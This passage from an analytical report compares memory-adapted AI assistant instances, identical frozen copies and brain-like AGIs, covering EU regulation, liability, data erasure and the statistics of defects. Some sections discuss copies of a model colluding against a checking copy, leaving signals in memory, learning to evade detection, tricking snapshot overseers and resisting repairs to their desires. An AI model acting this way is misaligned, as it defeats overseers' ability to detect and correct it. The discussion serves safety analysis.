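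In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems, and a risk score from the first affects the settings of two others. When the first system's maker improves it under an approved plan, the scores come to mean something slightly different. A system that monitors patients for signs of getting worse may then perform less well, although nobody has changed it and each system still matches its own assessment.

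CERRE advises the Commission to keep routine updates outside the rule, which would help companies that update often. It also suggests periodically reviewing the combined effect of updates, so that many small ones don't add up to an unassessed system, though it worries about the cost. The review would catch an assistant that changes a little every day.

The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for listed uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. *Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, which its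 AI Office was still working on in June 2026.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. CERRE finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the original provider about the change.

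If the retailer trains an adapter on its own hiring records, it has plainly changed the system. It becomes the provider if the vendor's assessment did not foresee the change and the change affects fairness or accuracy. If the vendor trains adapters for 400 retailers, it can argue that it planned all of them. Article 43(4) may not help, because a fine-tuning job that an employee orders is hardly automatic adaptation. The vendor would then have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition. The Act has no clear rule on whether the 400 versions are one system or 400, so it is uncertain whether testing a sample would be enough.

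Suppose the tool has memory and saves a note that a particular recruiter "prefers candidates from large chains". If the vendor's assessment covered such notes and limited their effect on rankings, the change was planned. If not, the note might be a substantial modification, but it would be unclear who made it, because the recruiter only used the product and the vendor's software wrote the note. Article 25 seems to be written for cases where somebody decided to modify the system.

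General-purpose assistants make this worse because they have no assessed purpose to compare with. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE is less sure whether the same is true of a company that gives the chatbot to all its staff and whose recruiters use it to summarise CVs. If the assistant has memory, it could gradually learn what a recruiter looks for and begin to recommend candidates, even though no one decided to use it for screening.

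### One third of the original compute

Separate rules cover the underlying general-purpose AI models. Their providers have had duties since August 2025, including technical documentation, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who carries these duties after a customer fine-tunes a model.

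Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover only its own modification.

A per-user adapter comes nowhere near this. A common estimate of training compute, in arithmetic operations, is

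6 × parameters × tokens processed.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold, a third of that, is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Training a user's adapter with ten passes through a million tokens of conversation takes at most about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. Ten passes through a company's billion tokens of documents would still reach only 1/500 of it.

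The number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the threshold amounts to a number of tokens. In this example, a customer would have to process 5 trillion tokens to cross it. A million users' adapters would together take 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the threshold, but the threshold applies to each modified model separately.

Compute is a convenient measure because a company can calculate it in advance, but it is a poor guide to safety. The adapters that weakened refusals in Alssum and colleagues' experiments took very little training. The one-third figure is only indicative, so a regulator could still argue that such an adapter had significantly raised systemic risk. But a customer reading the guidelines would reasonably assume it had no duties as a model provider.

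If the developer of the base model trains the adapters itself, it remains the provider, because the guidelines treat its later work as part of the same model's lifecycle. It would answer for a million different instances as one model. A start-up that trains adapters on somebody else's open model would fall below the compute threshold and would not take on the duties of a model provider. Memory profiles involve no training, so they add no compute to count toward the threshold.

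### Who pays for harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer stays responsible for later defects caused by software within its control. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer.

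A chatbot company would find it hard to escape responsibility for its memory feature, because it runs the servers that write and load the notes. It is unclear what would count as a defect. If someone whose notes included Cahyono's line about short answers got no warning about generator fumes and was poisoned, the company could reply that the user had asked for brevity. A court would also have to decide whether bad advice is a fault in the software. With an adapter, liability may depend on who controlled the change, since a business that downloads an open model and trains it in-house has modified it outside the developer's control.

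### Deleting what an instance has learned

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, lets people see the personal data a company holds about them, correct it and, on several grounds, have it erased. Stored notes fit these rights well because the user can read, change or delete them, though the company must also find whatever the software derived from them. Notes may also concern other people. If an assistant connected to a user's email records a friend's illness, the friend has rights over that note but probably doesn't know it exists.

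The law is less clear about model weights. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. California amended its privacy law in 2024 to cover AI systems that can output personal information. An adapter trained to remember one person's doctor and address would presumably count as personal data under both.

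Erasing one user's adapter is easy because the company can delete the whole file. Correcting an error in it, such as a wrong address, is harder because nobody can find the address among the adapter's numbers, though Li's lookup table would make such corrections possible. It is also unclear what a company should give a user who asks to see the data, since a file of 16.8 million numbers would be complete but useless to them.

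Erasing one person's data is harder when an adapter was trained on a whole team's messages. One of 200 employees might leave and ask for erasure of the messages that helped train it. The employer, which normally decides how the data is used, has to answer the request, and the start-up that trained the adapter has to carry it out. They can retrain without those messages, which takes a full training run for each such request, or argue that nobody could extract the messages from the adapter. Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete more than the raw data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-app company Everalbum delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

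Deletion also conflicts with some tools for overseeing instances. A provider that keeps weekly copies of an adapter also keeps data that users have since erased, and restoring an old copy would bring that data back. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and the GDPR allows an exception to erasure where another law requires storage. Companies usually have no such duty for consumer chatbots. If a user deletes the chatbot's notes after a harmful answer, the company may have to erase the only record of the instance that gave it.

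## Diverged instances, identical copies and brain-like AGIs compared

The assistants of late 2026 fall between identical frozen copies, which are in effect one system, and brain-like AGIs, which might share little with each other beyond the code that programmers wrote.

### Byrnes's picture of brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes's main hypothesis in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts (2022, last revised 2026), is that the human brain runs a kind of model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system learns how the world works, predicts where its possible plans would lead, and favours those it expects to bring reward. Byrnes places the reward function, which determines what counts as reward, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where it makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. In his view, all human desires, even the desire for justice, grow directly or indirectly out of these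 innate rewards.

Byrnes also thinks that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists would probably disagree, because they think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex.

In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the reward function and the learning rules, and this code would stay the same while the system ran. *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?*, the first post in Byrnes's series, compares such code to a genome. The system would learn the rest from experience, perhaps trillions of parameters. If one AGI spent five years running a shipping company and another with the same code spent them in a hospital, they could therefore know different things and want different things.

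In Byrnes's account, training and deployment would be the same process for a brain-like AGI. Suppose it has learned that higher prices reduce demand, and then reads that many studies find no job losses from minimum wages. It would work out a more detailed view that fits both and build on that view from then on. It would do this in the same way in the laboratory or at work, whereas a frozen language model's weights change only in the laboratory.

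Byrnes says nobody knows what reward function would make a brain-like AGI care about people, and that a wrong one would leave it indifferent to whether they live or die. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but says it could easily come sooner or later.

AGIs that learn separately wouldn't each need to be trained from scratch. Byrnes imagines raising and educating one person for decades, then duplicating that adult 1,000 times and sending the duplicates to 1,000 jobs. Each would need some training for the new job but wouldn't have to be raised and educated again. A company could do the same with a trained AGI. The copies would start out identical and begin to diverge on their first day at work.

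*Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (Byrnes, 2021) considers ten identical copies of a model comparable to an eight-year-old's brain, each of which spends the next hour on a different experience. Combining what the ten learned would be very useful. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects that within a decade or two, billions of human-like intelligences will be able to copy and merge their learning. Nobody has shown how to do this for a brain-like system. If it worked, copies could diverge during the day and become identical again overnight.

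### Tests, repairs and resets

The last column of the table assumes AGIs that learned separately from the start. Copies of one trained AGI would start out like the first column and become more like the last.

| | Identical frozen copies | Adapted instances of one base model | Brain-like AGIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a test of one apply to the others? | Yes, with the same input and settings | Partly, since memory or an adapter may have changed the behaviour | Very little |
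| Does one repair reach all of them? | Yes | It reaches all of them but may not work in each | New code reaches all of them, but what they have learned remains |
| Can an overseer reset behaviour? | Yes, by starting a new session | Yes, by deleting notes or restoring an old adapter | Only by going back to an earlier snapshot and losing the experience since |
| Can they predict one another? | Very well | Fairly well | Only by getting to know one another |

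Testers could still learn something about a population of brain-like AGIs by raising 50 individuals from the same code in different environments and counting how many turned out dangerous. The result would be evidence about the code and the environments, but it wouldn't show that the particular AGI a customer was using was safe.

Looking inside each AGI would be difficult too. Byrnes gives the example of a charismatic salesperson, whose skill may consist of thousands of habits that are hard to put into words. An AGI might have millions of such learned items, all unlabeled and constantly changing. Overseers would have to keep pausing the AGI to re-examine it, while a less careful competitor could run its own at full speed.

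Repairs are hard for a similar reason. Chan notes that many alignment methods, including the reinforcement learning that companies use to shape a model's behaviour, assume a single base model that doesn't change. This training is too expensive to repeat constantly. A company that finds a fault in the reward function of its brain-like AGIs could presumably send new code to all of them overnight, but the code would change only what each AGI learned next. Desires from the old rewards might take a long time to fade, and an AGI that wanted to keep them might resist.

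Byrnes illustrates resets with a newly elected president who wants to stay honest. The president can give an honest accountant the passwords to every bank account and ask them to report anything suspicious, but can't dictate what the president will want six months later. One safeguard would be to periodically restart an earlier snapshot of the AGI and let it veto the current version's actions. Byrnes likes the idea but notes that the later version might trick the earlier one, or might have changed for the better, in which case the snapshot would hold it back.

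### Prediction and cooperation between copies

Identical copies can cooperate without communicating, because each can use its own choice to predict the other's. Suppose two copies of a frozen model try to pick the same word from a list of 1,000. If the model picks "apple" 60% of the time, the copies match at least 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 0.1% for random guesses.

Now suppose one user's notes are full of references to sailing, and their instance picks "apple" only 10% of the time. The two instances would match about 6% of the time if their other choices were spread over many words. A few notes can therefore make coordinating without communicating much harder, though still far easier than for strangers.

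This matters when a company uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work, which it might do if the older models it trusts are too weak to judge that work. The two copies could cooperate against the company. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains how memory complicates such checks. If the checker can read the working copy's memory, the working copy can leave signals there, but otherwise the checker knows less than the copy it is checking. The company may also struggle to test the checker's loyalty with fake signals, because making one look genuine might require simulating months of earlier memories.

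A company could instead use an older model that it trusts and keep that model's weights fixed. It would also have to hide the older model's verdicts from the working copy, which could otherwise learn from them how to avoid being caught.

Brain-like AGIs with separate histories would have to learn about one another by observation, but they could still work together by talking, as people do. Byrnes points out that a billion AGIs exchanging ideas in language would make up a larger AGI. Divergence makes it harder for instances to coordinate without communicating, but it doesn't prevent them from making agreements openly or through notes that both can read.

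### A defect in one of every thousand instances

If a provider runs a million instances, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious defect, an average of 1,000 will be defective, however the defect arises.

If the instances are identical frozen copies, the defect is either in their shared weights or not. There is a 0.1% chance that all million have it and a 99.9% chance that none do. If each instance acquires the defect independently, the count stays close to 1,000, with a standard deviation of

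√(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32.

Testing is much more likely to catch a shared defect than independent ones, because testing any copy tests all of them. If one test reveals a shared defect 30% of the time, ten tests reveal it 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). With independent defects, ten randomly chosen instances have only about a 1% chance of including a defective one, and 300 have a 26% chance. Finding one defective instance also helps less, because the other 999 or so stay defective unless the discovery points to a common cause.

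Suppose testing catches a shared defect 95% of the time. The chance that the model has the defect and passes anyway is 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000, so an average of 50 defective instances remain after testing. If the defects are independent and the provider tests 3,000 instances, it finds about three and leaves about 997. Independent defects therefore do far more harm on average if total harm is the sum of the harm to each user.

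The comparison changes if simultaneous failures make one another worse. Suppose hospitals could cope if 10,000 assistants failed in the same week, but not if a million did. Independent defects would almost never cause 10,000 failures in a week, because that is nearly 300 standard deviations above the average. A shared defect would cause more than that whenever it got past the tests, and a defect that only a rare situation triggers could get past thousands of tests.

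Adapted instances fall between these cases because their defects have some causes in common. A correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the defects go together, from 0 for independent defects to 1 for identical copies. The standard deviation of the count is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)),

where N is the number of instances and p is the chance that any one of them is defective. Suppose ρ is only 0.01. Finding that one instance is defective then raises the chance that another is from 0.1% to about 1.1%. This seems a weak connection, but it raises the standard deviation from 32 to about 3,200. In most cases there would probably be far fewer than 1,000 defective instances, and occasionally there would be many thousands.

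Diverged instances can still share faults that come from their common weights, the software that writes their notes, or notes that many users have in common. In Cahyono's experiments, a single line about short answers made all five models leave out more safety information. If 5% of a million instances had a line like that, up to 50,000 could have the same fault. A tester could find it by trying one instance with the line, but would have to think of testing that line.

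Brain-like AGIs would not have fully independent defects either. If they all ran the same flawed reward function, they could develop related defects despite very different lives.

### Whether learning has to change the weights

How closely assistants come to resemble brain-like AGIs depends partly on whether they can learn what they need through notes. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that they can't learn everything that way. Byrnes's standard is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its weights changed permanently as it learned, and each skill built on earlier ones. Byrnes says no collection of notes could replace the 20 years that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert.

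Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which developers train a language model on text that contains no linear algebra, then put linear algebra textbooks into its context window and ask it hard questions that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail to answer them.

This is because a language model produces each word fragment in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, and Byrnes thinks that understanding linear algebra takes more successive steps like this than one pass allows. The model can write notes, but it has to read them on the next pass with the same weights, so they are just more text it has to understand. By contrast, a student's brain changes as she reads, so after some weeks the textbook begins to make sense to her.

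A commenter replied that a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own way of processing text, so that later passes could absorb a new idea quickly and build on it. Reinforcement learning might teach this skill, though the commenter agreed that current models lack it. Byrnes answered that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model with no prior exposure to linear algebra. The commenter also suggested that AI could automate AI research without inventing new fields, because that research draws on statistics and computer science, which are already well developed.

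Nobody has run the experiment. In March 2026, Byrnes also cited reports that language models fall back on familiar concepts in very new research, and that they had not given mathematicians useful new ways of thinking. AI systems have since proved several famous conjectures, which considerably weakens this evidence. The proofs don't settle the matter, because Byrnes doubts that language models could create entire new fields without outside help by any method, including changes to their own weights.

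The opposing view is in *When Memories Get Good* (2026), a post by HunterJay, who calls the approach "prosaic continual learning". When a model finishes a task, it writes a few short notes to keep permanently in its context window, along with longer documents that it can look up. HunterJay gives some invented but plausible numbers. A context window holds a million tokens, and a task uses half of it. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes for each, the other half fills up in

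500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

By then the company may have released a better model, which can take over the notes and shorten them. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts more than a year.

HunterJay thinks notes work imperfectly today because they are hard to write well. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy doesn't and guess how that copy will interpret a sentence. Companies could train this skill by giving the notes to a new copy and rewarding the model for how well the copy does. Most of the copy's tasks should be similar to the original one, but some should be unrelated, so that it learns when to ignore the notes. HunterJay has not tested this method and warns that it could produce dense, hard-to-read notes, which would reduce one of the main safety advantages of notes.

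HunterJay also sees practical drawbacks in giving each user separate weights, because a company would have to retrain them for every new model and would serve users less efficiently. Adapters reduce the inefficiency but not the need to retrain.

Two papers from 2026 partly support both sides. *Continual Learning in Transition* argues that longer context windows alone will not be enough for long tasks, and that memory stores get worse as outdated and low-quality entries pile up. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues) concludes that some kinds of change need learning in the weights, while tools outside the model are enough for others.

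Changing the weights doesn't guarantee understanding either. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that taught Qwen3 models 20 facts, one after another. The models could recite a new fact more easily than they could use it to answer other questions. Training on varied examples worked better than repeating the same one.

In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), Samuel Knoche describes an experiment in which Google researchers had a model learn Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, one after the other. A standard model that learned only through its context largely lost the first language when it learned the second. A version in which some weights also changed, at several different speeds, did nearly as well as when it learned one language alone. Knoche thinks notes may be enough for practical purposes, but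 suspects that only changes to weights can create new abstractions.

Some researchers expect that kind of learning soon. According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that someone would solve continual learning satisfactorily in 2026. In December the leading chatbots still relied on stored notes to learn about their users.

Byrnes and HunterJay disagree less about ordinary jobs than their conclusions suggest. An office assistant mostly needs facts that notes can record, such as which folder holds the reports and which customers prefer German. Byrnes's argument applies to work that requires new concepts. Byrnes says that even an eight-hour programming task may require little learning from a model that has already seen billions of lines of code. If most jobs are like these, most instances could diverge through text that people can read.

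Readable notes would still leave a safety problem. Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that new beliefs can change how a system acts on its values even if its weights never change. Suppose two copies of an assistant both try to be helpful and honest to people. If one concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, and saves that conclusion, it will apply those values very differently from a copy that never considered the question. Herd thinks the order of a system's experiences could heavily affect the result, so two copies might settle on different values.

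Herd proposed testing this with existing models in text-based virtual worlds. The experiments with stored notes described earlier support part of the argument, because notes alone changed how often models refused harmful requests and agreed with their users. But they mostly show models misjudging a situation and are not evidence that a model revised its values after thinking them over. In a later comment on Knoche's article, Herd was somewhat more hopeful about aligning systems that keep learning, but still not very optimistic.

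### What divergence may improve

Diverged instances are less likely than identical copies to fail all at once, and they may also be harder to attack all at once. Someone who finds wording that gets past a frozen model's refusals can use it on every copy, but an instance with different notes or a different adapter may respond differently. However, memory and fine-tuning often weaken refusals, which would make some instances easier to attack.

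Diverged instances can also correct one another's mistakes. Suppose three instances each answer 90% of questions correctly, and the user accepts the majority's answer. The majority is right 97.2% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time if the instances are identical and always give the same answer. Diverged instances of one base model would probably fall between these figures. For example, all three might get the same 5% of questions wrong because of a gap in their shared training. If their other errors were independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time.

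Learning during use could also help overseers. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a developer could quickly retrain a system that had handled a new situation badly, although it isn't clear that methods for learning skills will work equally well for values. An honest system that remembered its past actions could also explain them better. A reader of that article added that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its real values better than its answers do, because those choices are harder to fake. Liang and colleagues' experiments give this some support, since the notes showed models stretching a user's permission.

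A provider that mainly wants to avoid simultaneous failures could train two or three base models separately on different data and divide its users evenly among them, instead of letting a million instances drift. With two models, a defect in one would affect at most half the users, and testers could still examine each fixed model before release. The models might share some faults if their developers used similar data and methods.
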